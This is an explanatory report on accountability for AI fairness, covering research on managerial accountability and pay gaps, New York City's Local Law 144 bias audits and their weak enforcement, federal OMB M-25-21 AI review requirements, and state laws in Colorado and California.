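People tend to shift towards the opinion of those they answer to when they know what it is. Once they have committed themselves, they tend to look for arguments in their own defence. Judging people only by results can make this worse, because someone who has made a bad decision then has more reason to hope that it turns out well. This may help to explain why rating managers on diversity had so little effect, although employers rated them in different ways.

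Accountability can also add errors. In other experiments by Tetlock, people who had to justify their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant details than people who did not. A reviewer who has to defend a report may fill it with everything she found, then let the least useful parts influence her conclusion.

For the hiring tool, these findings favour asking the product manager to explain her choice of cut-off before she announces it. The compliance officer should not share his opinion until he has heard her reasons, because otherwise she may write the file to match it. He should also ask how she tested the cut-off, because she could have picked the test period with the best impact ratio.

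Letting people explain a decision is different from making them answer for it. Belliveau (2012) studied managers who learned, before setting pay, that they could give employees an explanation for a low rise. The managers treated the explanation as a substitute for money for women but not for men. The explanation went to someone who could not change the decision, so it made an unequal result easier to deliver. A letter explaining the retailer's software to a rejected applicant could have the same weakness unless somebody can reconsider the rejection.

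### Pay decisions at one company

Castilla (2015), in *Accounting for the Gap*, followed almost 9,000 employees of a large private company before and after it made managers accountable for pay decisions. Before the change, women, ethnic minorities and employees born outside the United States received smaller pay rises than US-born white men with the same performance rating, job, unit and manager. For most of these groups, the shortfall was about 0.4% to 0.6% of pay in a given year, or $200 to $300 on a salary of $50,000. Castilla found no clear shortfall for Asian-American employees.

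In 2004 Castilla presented these results to the chief executive and eight other senior staff, and the company changed its procedure:

1. An employee's immediate manager still rated their performance.
2. A senior manager set the rise and completed a form briefly justifying the amount.
3. A new committee compiled the rises awarded in every unit, for each level of performance.
4. Top executives received the committee's reports each year and could compare units and divisions.

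*Achieving Meritocracy in the Workplace* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2016) reports that the committee could also change a senior manager's decision. The arrangement therefore fully met Bovens's definition of accountability.

Castilla compared 1996–2003 with 2005–2009 in a single analysis and found that the pay gap had shrunk by more than chance was likely to explain. The distribution of performance ratings did not shift against any group, so the company had not simply moved the bias to an earlier stage.

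The figures are too imprecise to establish that the remaining differences are negligible, as MIT Sloan Management Review calls them. In one of Castilla's checks, limited to employees whose managers had worked at the company throughout, the estimated shortfall for African-American employees was 0.4% before the change and 0.6% after it. The later estimate had a margin of error of nearly six percentage points, so the gap could have disappeared or grown. The direct comparison of the two periods is better evidence that the gap narrowed, but it doesn't show that it closed.

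Castilla also had no second company for comparison. In a talk about the research, Castilla (2011) called it a field experiment, but the company did not choose at random which of its more than 2,600 managers would face the new rules. Something else that happened around 2004 could therefore have contributed to the results. Senior managers knew that a researcher had found unequal pay, and this knowledge alone might have made them more careful. Because the company introduced the forms, the committee and the wider access to pay information together, the study cannot show which of them mattered.

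Even so, this study comes closer than the research on management jobs to the kind of fairness that an AI review tests. It compares the rewards given to people whom the company had rated as equally good. If the ratings were biased, though, equal pay for equal ratings would preserve that bias.

### Symbolic compliance

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, was much less hopeful about structures like these. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Edelman argued that US civil rights law banned employers from discriminating but left unclear what they had to do to comply. Employers responded with measures that outsiders could see, such as equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Personnel specialists and lawyers promoted these as the proper response to the law, and other employers copied them. In later work, Edelman argued that courts had come to treat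 such structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked, so an employer could gain legal protection from an office that had changed no decisions.

Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger found that grievance procedures did not reduce the number of civil rights complaints that employees took to the government, as Dobbin and colleagues report. The researchers concluded that employers often bypassed their own procedures when someone complained. In a study of surgeons at two hospitals, Kellogg describes a broader pattern in which an organisation sets up a formal programme to signal compliance but keeps it apart from everyday work. Kellogg adds that a programme can fail even when top managers sincerely support it, because the employees it is meant to help often don't use it.

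Edelman's account and the findings on committees and diversity staff can both be right, even though they seem to conflict, because the estimates for the 708 workplaces are averages. If half of the diversity committees were symbolic and changed nothing, the other half would have had about twice the average effect. An employer therefore cannot infer from the average gain that its own committee is effective.

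Edelman's own research with Petterson also suggests how an office that starts as a symbol can become useful. They found that equal opportunity departments increased diversity only indirectly, by expanding recruitment programmes. Once an organisation has hired people to work on a problem, some of them will try to solve it, whatever the reason they were hired.

The EU AI Act sets no numerical limit for fairness, which leaves AI governance with the ambiguity that Edelman considered the starting point. Companies, consultants and standards bodies will strongly influence what counts as compliance, and they may settle on whatever is easiest to document. A retailer could appoint an accountable owner, convene a board and file a review every six months without ever changing its hiring tool's cut-off.

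An outsider would have to ask what happened to particular decisions to tell the difference. In Castilla's company, that would mean asking how many pay rises the committee had changed and whether senior managers had revised others because they expected questions.

### From managers to models

None of these studies measured the fairness of an AI system, so an organisation that relies on them has to assume that what changed managers' decisions would also change its software's results.

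The organisations that adopt such structures differ from those that do not. Companies with an AI review board may also have more money, better data and more capable engineers, and would probably have fairer systems even without the board. Similarly, US hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to test their AI on local patients. The fixed-effects model controls for differences that stay constant, but many companies set up AI boards just as they are replacing their systems and hiring specialists. Even comparing the same company before and after could therefore wrongly attribute improvements from better software to the board.

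The research on 708 workplaces also measured a different outcome. It counted who held management jobs, which can change without any decision becoming fairer. Suppose the retailer sets up a committee that advertises jobs more widely, and the number of applicants from group B doubles from 100 to 200. The hiring tool still forwards 41% of them and 50% of the 400 applicants from group A. Group B's share of the people forwarded rises from 17% to 29%, which would look like a success in a study of workforce composition. But the impact ratio is still 0.82, and a capable applicant from group B has the same chance of being forwarded as before.

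Wider recruitment may help group B more than a small improvement in the software. But a finding that committees change who works at a company does not show that they also correct models, so an organisation should measure the two effects separately.

Some features of software should make accountability more effective. A reviewer can rerun last year's CVs through a model with a new cut-off or different names and see the result the same day. Castilla needed several years of pay decisions from thousands of managers. No reviewer could ask those managers to set the same rises again as if the employees were of another race, because they would recognise the files and guess the purpose. Software is also easier to correct. Once the retailer corrects a cut-off, the new one applies to every later applicant until somebody changes it, whereas a company that wants thousands of managers to change a habit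 has to persuade each of them.

The kind of resistance that Dobbin and colleagues describe should also matter less with software, which won't resent the review, but the people who use the software can still resist. Recruiters in two of the retailer's offices opened the CVs below the cut-off only to get past a block, much as the managers at Swift used a test without scoring it.

Other differences make accountability harder to apply to a model than to managers. Much of its effect on managers came from their expectation that somebody would ask for their reasons. A model can't be influenced this way, so accountability has to act on the people who build, buy and configure it. The company Castilla studied employed everyone who set its pay, but the engineers who could change the hiring tool's model work for and answer to a vendor. It is also easier to tune a model to a known test than to get thousands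 of managers to aim for one.

Another reason for caution is that change was slow in the employment studies. Dobbin and Kalev measured gains about seven years after a company set up a committee. A vendor may replace a model several times in that period, so a committee would have to correct faults faster than new versions introduce them. None of the studies tested whether a committee could do this.

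A large employer could learn more by running its own experiment. For example, an employer with 40 similar hiring tools might be able to afford to appoint owners and start reviews for only 20 of them this year. If it chose the 20 by lot, the two groups should differ only by chance at the start. After a year, an independent tester would calculate the impact ratio for every tool in the same way. If the ratios of similar tools have a standard deviation of about 0.1, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true average improvement of 0.09.

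The employer would have to keep the two groups apart. An owner who learned to correct a cut-off on one tool might mention it to a colleague who runs a tool in the other group, and the comparison would then understate what the owners and reviews had achieved. The employer would also need a rule for stopping the experiment on any tool whose results were clearly harming applicants.

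## What happened when AI reviews were required

Several governments have required organisations to review AI systems, and the results provide more direct evidence than studies of pay and promotion. Organisations may skip the required reviews or do them badly, and even a good review may not lead to fairer treatment of the people affected. Researchers and official auditors have mostly measured whether reviews took place, and sometimes how good they were.

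### New York City's yearly bias audit

Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion decisions unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The employer must publish a summary on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. It must also tell them how to request a different assessment, but it doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

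Local Law 144 does not require employers to act on an audit's result. If a tool selects one group at half the rate of another, the employer can comply by publishing that figure and continuing to use the tool. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, but a separate body, the city's Commission on Human Rights, enforces the city's own anti-discrimination law. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, explain that Local Law 144 relies on informed choice by job-seekers, who are supposed to read the audits and avoid employers with unfair tools, giving employers and vendors a reason to improve them. People who urgently need work may not be able to avoid those employers.

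The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered. Two companies could use the same model on similar applicants, and only one would need an audit.

If the retailer hired in New York, the law would probably have applied to its CV-scoring tool at first, because only applicants above the cut-off reached a recruiter. Once recruiters had to read the other CVs too, the retailer's lawyers could argue that the score no longer outweighed everything else, so the tool needed no audit. Even an audit would not have revealed the gap between older and younger applicants, because the law does not cover age.

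### How many employers published an audit

Five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job-seekers and search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

The researchers did not conclude that the other employers had broken the law. Some may not have used such tools, or may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. Others may have been waiting for an auditor, sent the notice by email, or put the report on a page that the students missed. Some may have done an audit and decided not to publish it. Because an outsider cannot tell these cases apart, the researchers could count the employers that had visibly complied but could not determine how many had failed to comply. They call this result "null compliance".

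Employers with poor audit results had a financial reason not to publish them. At $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation would cost at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case that drew on a published audit could cost much more. The published audits are therefore likely to come from employers with better results.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and still found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. They also checked whether employers repeated the audit, which is required every year while the tool is in use. Of 25 reports from 2023, they could match only 13 with a report from 2024. In some of the other 12 cases, the employer may have stopped using the tool, or the researchers may have missed the second report.

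The law led some employers to avoid automated hiring tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing it, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Whether applicants benefited depends on how those employers chose people instead, and the law does not require anyone to audit those other methods.

### What the published audits contained

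Gerchick and colleagues collected 44 reports containing 116 audits, from July 2023 to early November 2024, and found that the quality of the audits was often poor. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants. In several, the applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest. Missing data can move an impact ratio from one side of 0.8 to the other, as it could have for group B at the retailer.

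Most reports used records of real applicants, but 16% used test data, which the law permits when an employer has too few real records. Some auditors gave imaginary applicants scores from a random number generator. Random scores treat every group alike on average, so those audits could not have detected a biased tool. Another set of test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group. These audits come very close to symbolic compliance, because they let the employer publish a report without anyone learning how the tool treats people.

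Real data could be hard to interpret too. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, and many of the results were identical, apparently because they came from the same analysis. This may have been lawful, because auditors can pool data from several employers. But an applicant to JetBlue could not tell how many of the people in its audit had applied there.

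Auditors also applied the law's definitions differently. In 54% of audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor compares every group with the most selected one. In 86% of audits, the researchers could not find the date the employer first used the tool, which the law requires employers to disclose.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is easy to misread as a finding that half of the tools discriminate. Wright and colleagues had found that nearly all ratios in an earlier, smaller collection were above 0.8, and the two results are compatible because a single audit compares many groups. If an audit reports 20 ratios and each has a 4% chance of being below 0.8, the chance that at least one will be is

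1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.56, or 56%

Real ratios within an audit are related to each other, so this is only a rough guide. It still shows that a low ratio somewhere in an audit is a reason to look more closely at the tool, but isn't enough to judge it.

All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone. Gerchick and colleagues found that 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio involved a group of non-white applicants selected at less than four-fifths of the rate for white applicants. The other 59% had fewer clear trends.

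Some employers, vendors and auditors drew much stronger conclusions than the data supported. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", though the public version apparently omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" even where most applicants' demographic data were missing. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on any point.

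The 13 repeated reports could not show whether tools became fairer after an audit. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the previous year's reports. Others used newer data but did not give the tool's version, so a change in the impact ratio could have come from a new model, different applicants or a different choice of records. Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers cannot know whether the law is reducing or increasing employment discrimination.

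Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and require the agency to keep all the audits in one public place. They also recommend that each report list the employer's contacts, identify who reviewed the results, and explain how the employer decides whether to change the tool. Readers could then see whether the employer has an accountability structure behind its audit, which an impact ratio cannot show.

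### Enforcement in New York

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In testimony on a later bill, the department said it was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources to acquire that expertise.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The auditors called enforcement "ineffective". The department relied mainly on complaints, but when the auditors rang the city's helpline to report problems with hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that one caller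 was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

The city received very few complaints, but that does not reliably show that employers were complying, because complaints might have gone to the wrong office.

The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some concerning the auditor's independence or methods. An investigation might not confirm all of them, but a few borderline cases can't explain so large a difference. According to DLA Piper, the department had not followed its own written procedure for such checks or consulted the experts available at the city's technology office.

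The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Timko and Schmidt report that it accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers repeat their audits, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding breaches that nobody had reported. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting Group, sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main points.

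Enforcement may now become tougher, though this is a forecast rather than a record of cases. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's briefing from November, reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how algorithmic and automated employment tools affect employees. That study could provide the missing evidence on fairness if it measures what happens to people as well as how many audits employers have published.

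### Required reviews in US federal agencies

Federal agencies face a stricter rule than New York's employers, because they must stop using a system that does not meet the requirements. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, set this rule in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum usually called M-25-21.

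The main duties apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety, or on their access to things such as work, housing or credit. Suppose an agency wants software to screen applicants for federal jobs, a use that the memorandum presumes to be high-impact. The agency has to take these steps:

1. Test the software before using it, in a way that reflects the results it expects in real use.
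2. Write an impact assessment covering the software's purpose, data, costs and likely effects on civil rights, with a schedule for reassessing it.
3. Give the assessment to a reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the software.
4. Have a responsible official read the reviewer's comments and sign to accept the risk.
5. Monitor the software in use, train the staff who operate it, and offer human review and appeals where appropriate.

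The official who signs for each system is in effect its named owner, and the memorandum encourages agencies to choose someone who is already accountable for the programme's results. The independent reviewer is a weak check on this official, because the reviewer can raise concerns but cannot stop the official from signing.

Above them, a chief AI officer oversees compliance across the agency. Each larger agency also needs an AI governance board. The agency's deputy head or an equivalent official chairs the board, which includes the offices responsible for civil rights.

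The chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. The officer must explain the waiver in writing, report it to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days, and decide every year whether it is still valid. The agency must also publish a summary. Small pilot programmes are exempt without a waiver if the chief AI officer certifies them.

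### How the wording on discrimination changed

M-25-21 replaced a 2024 memorandum from the Biden administration. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) compares the two and finds that the new version keeps much of the earlier memorandum's structure and part of its concern for civil rights. Friedler contributed to the 2024 memorandum.

The duty to look for unfairness weakened. Crowell & Moring's *OMB releases final guidance memo on the government’s use of AI* explains that the 2024 version required agencies to assess a system's effect on equity and fairness before using it in ways that affected people's rights, and to mitigate any algorithmic discrimination they found. They also had to test whether the system's performance differed significantly across demographic groups.

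M-25-21 requires less. The impact assessment must cover possible effects on civil rights and describe plans to reduce expected harms, "such as unlawful discrimination". Agencies must also monitor for effects that may break civil rights laws. But the memo does not require them to compare results between groups, so an agency could complete every step for its job-screening software without calculating an impact ratio.

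The Office of Management and Budget's 2024 memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, listed both "equitableness" and "fairness" among the things AI could undermine. The 2025 list is otherwise very similar and keeps "fairness" but omits "equitableness", a small example of the shift.

The word "unlawful" makes an agency's duty depend on what the government considers illegal. Later in April 2025, the Federal Register (2025) published an executive order against disparate-impact liability, which the order described as a tool for pursuing results determined by characteristics such as race. An agency that follows this view may see no unlawful discrimination in a large gap in selection rates unless someone intended it. The 2024 wording would have given the agency a reason to investigate the gap anyway.

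### What agencies did by the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the requirements for high-impact AI or stop using it. They also publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, which let outsiders check some of what they did.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) examined the 2025 inventories, in which 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 AI uses. Agencies classed 445 of them (12.3%) as high-impact. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some required information about how the agency was managing risks.

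That figure covers only what agencies reported. An agency might have tested a system and left the box empty, or filled it in after a superficial test. Agencies began publishing the inventories in January, so some may have completed the missing work between then and the deadline. Still, the inventories often didn't show people outside the government whether a system had an appeals process or an independent review.

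For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Their statements differ from their updated inventories in several ways.

| Agency | What officials told FedScoop | What the inventory contained |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | All practices in place, non-compliant uses paused or discontinued | One high-impact use, which removes personal information from text |
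| NASA | Safeguards in place for its one high-impact use | Monitoring plans unfinished and independent review incomplete |
| Veterans Affairs | Requirements met | Compliance details for 90 deployed uses, and four others withdrawn from deployment |
| State | No uses decommissioned | One pilot retired, and no appeals information for two other uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Checks still under way | One use no longer classed as high-impact, and one deployed use not yet compliant |
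| Energy | No reply | Two deployed uses no longer classed as high-impact |

Veterans Affairs is the most encouraging case. It had by far the most high-impact uses in the table, including software that helps review colonoscopies and breast exams, and it filled in all nine compliance fields for each use in operation. It also took four systems out of use or returned them to development. A deadline with a consequence seems to have prompted action, although the inventory does not show whether the four systems had treated anyone unfairly.

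NASA officials said the safeguards were in place while the agency's inventory listed two of them as unfinished, which shows why a statement of compliance is not enough. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, and Homeland Security did not reply or publish updated inventories. A partial government shutdown had restricted Homeland Security for more than 50 days, but the department was also using some of the most contested systems, including an app that identifies people from photographs taken during law enforcement operations.

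### Reclassifying a system instead of reviewing it

An agency can also avoid the requirements by deciding that a system is not high-impact. This is sometimes reasonable. The Energy Department's two reclassified uses were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, a general-purpose assistant that may have little influence on decisions about individuals.

Other cases are harder to judge. Brookings matched 207 uses that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024 with entries in the 2025 inventories. Agencies classed 175 of these (85%) as high-impact under the new rules and downgraded the other 32. The downgraded uses included nine Justice Department law enforcement systems, and some of the 32 helped to sort threats at FBI field offices or support investigations. Agencies upgraded eight other uses to high-impact. The true totals could be higher because some agencies did not give their systems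 permanent identification numbers, which left the matching incomplete.

For more than half of the downgraded uses, agencies said that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports another 110 uses that agencies decided were not high-impact, even though they fell into categories presumed to be. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventories for Brookings, called the definition "extremely narrow". Friedler told FedScoop that the definition could confuse some officials and give others a loophole.

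Their criticism is convincing because people and software often decide together. An investigator who reads only the tips that software ranks highest makes every decision herself, but she may never see the tips it ranks low. Friedler would prefer to ask whether AI is part of the decision, which is easier to establish. That would bring many more systems under review, and agencies would need more staff to review them well.

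Employers in New York can avoid review in much the same way, because they decide whether a tool's score outweighs everything else. In both places, the organisation that would have to carry out the review decides whether it is needed. The federal rules are better in one respect. An agency that exempts a system from a presumed category has to put its reasons in writing and publish a summary, and people can criticise the 110 exemptions only because agencies had to disclose them.

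Formal waivers have been rare so far. FedScoop found one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Energy Department had waived the independent review of a document search tool. The department classified the tool as not high-impact, so it may not have needed the waiver. Few agencies will want to request a waiver of one requirement when reclassifying the system removes them all.

The inventories can also become less informative even if agencies keep complying. Friedler told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs had published more detail in 2024 about how it protected veterans from inappropriate uses of AI. The department may have kept the same protections and stopped describing them, but outsiders can no longer check whether they are still in place.

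### How New York City oversees its own agencies

New York City has asked much less of its own departments than the federal government has of its agencies. Outside hiring, city departments mostly have to report which algorithmic tools they use, and nobody has to audit the results. One such tool predicts which children are most likely to suffer severe harm, to help the city's child welfare agency decide which cases to examine first.

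In February 2023, the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, published an audit of AI governance at four city agencies. It found that the city had no effective framework and that the agencies had developed their own incomplete approaches. City & State (2023) reports that Mayor Eric Adams had discontinued the post of algorithms management and policy officer. A law passed in 2022 kept most of the reporting requirements, so for a time agencies still had to submit reports but no longer had that officer to follow them up. The city was advertising for a director of artificial intelligence when the audit appeared.

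DiNapoli's office audited the city's AI governance again in 2026. *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (McDonough, 2026) reports that the city had only partially implemented the recommendations made three years earlier. One remaining weakness was that the city relied on agencies to report their own tools (Route Fifty, 2026), so a tool is missing from the city's list if an agency overlooks it or decides that it doesn't count.

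The city's technology office replied that its March 2026 report had documented a record number of tools. That number could rise because agencies are reporting more honestly or because they are using more AI, and neither would show that the tools treat people fairly. The comptroller's two audits didn't measure fairness either, only whether the city had rules, owners and procedures. The second audit found that after three years, the city had made only some of the changes recommended in the first, which had no power to compel them.

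The lack of binding duties does not fully explain the slow progress. The city changed mayors between the two audits, and private employers published few audits even though Local Law 144 imposed a binding duty on them. DiNapoli found in 2025 that New York State also lacked an effective framework for governing its own agencies' use of AI.

### Colorado's repeal and California's alternative

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have gone further than New York's. A company that used AI to make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to, would have had to assess the system's impact every year. It would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and report any it found to the state's attorney general. Lawmakers postponed the law from February to June 2026, then repealed the yearly assessments in May, before the requirement took effect.

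Governor Jared Polis had signed the original law despite objecting that it regulated the results of AI systems whether or not anyone intended to discriminate. He also worried about its effect on the technology industry. Businesses argued that the definitions were vague, that small companies would have to pay for lawyers and consultants, and that different rules in every state would be hard to follow. Consumer and labour groups replied that people rejected by software cannot see how it treats others like them, and that without regular assessments, those people would have to prove discrimination using records that only the company holds.

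New York's experience gives each side some support. Employers there spent money on audits from which the public often learned very little, which strengthens the case against requiring more of them. But New York required only publication, whereas Colorado would have combined the assessment with a duty to prevent discrimination, so the weakness of New York's approach does not show that Colorado's would have failed. There are no results to settle the argument because no company had to complete an assessment under the Colorado law.

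California's civil rights regulations on automated decisions in employment, which took effect in October 2025, encourage employers to test their tools for bias but do not require it. If an applicant sues, the court can consider as evidence whether the employer tested the tool, the quality of the tests, how recent they were, the results and how the employer responded.

This gives employers a reason to carry out good tests and act on the results, which New York's law does not. A retailer that had measured the gap for older applicants, changed the cut-off and checked the result would have evidence to show a court. But the incentive depends on somebody suing, because otherwise a judge may never see an employer's tests, good or bad.
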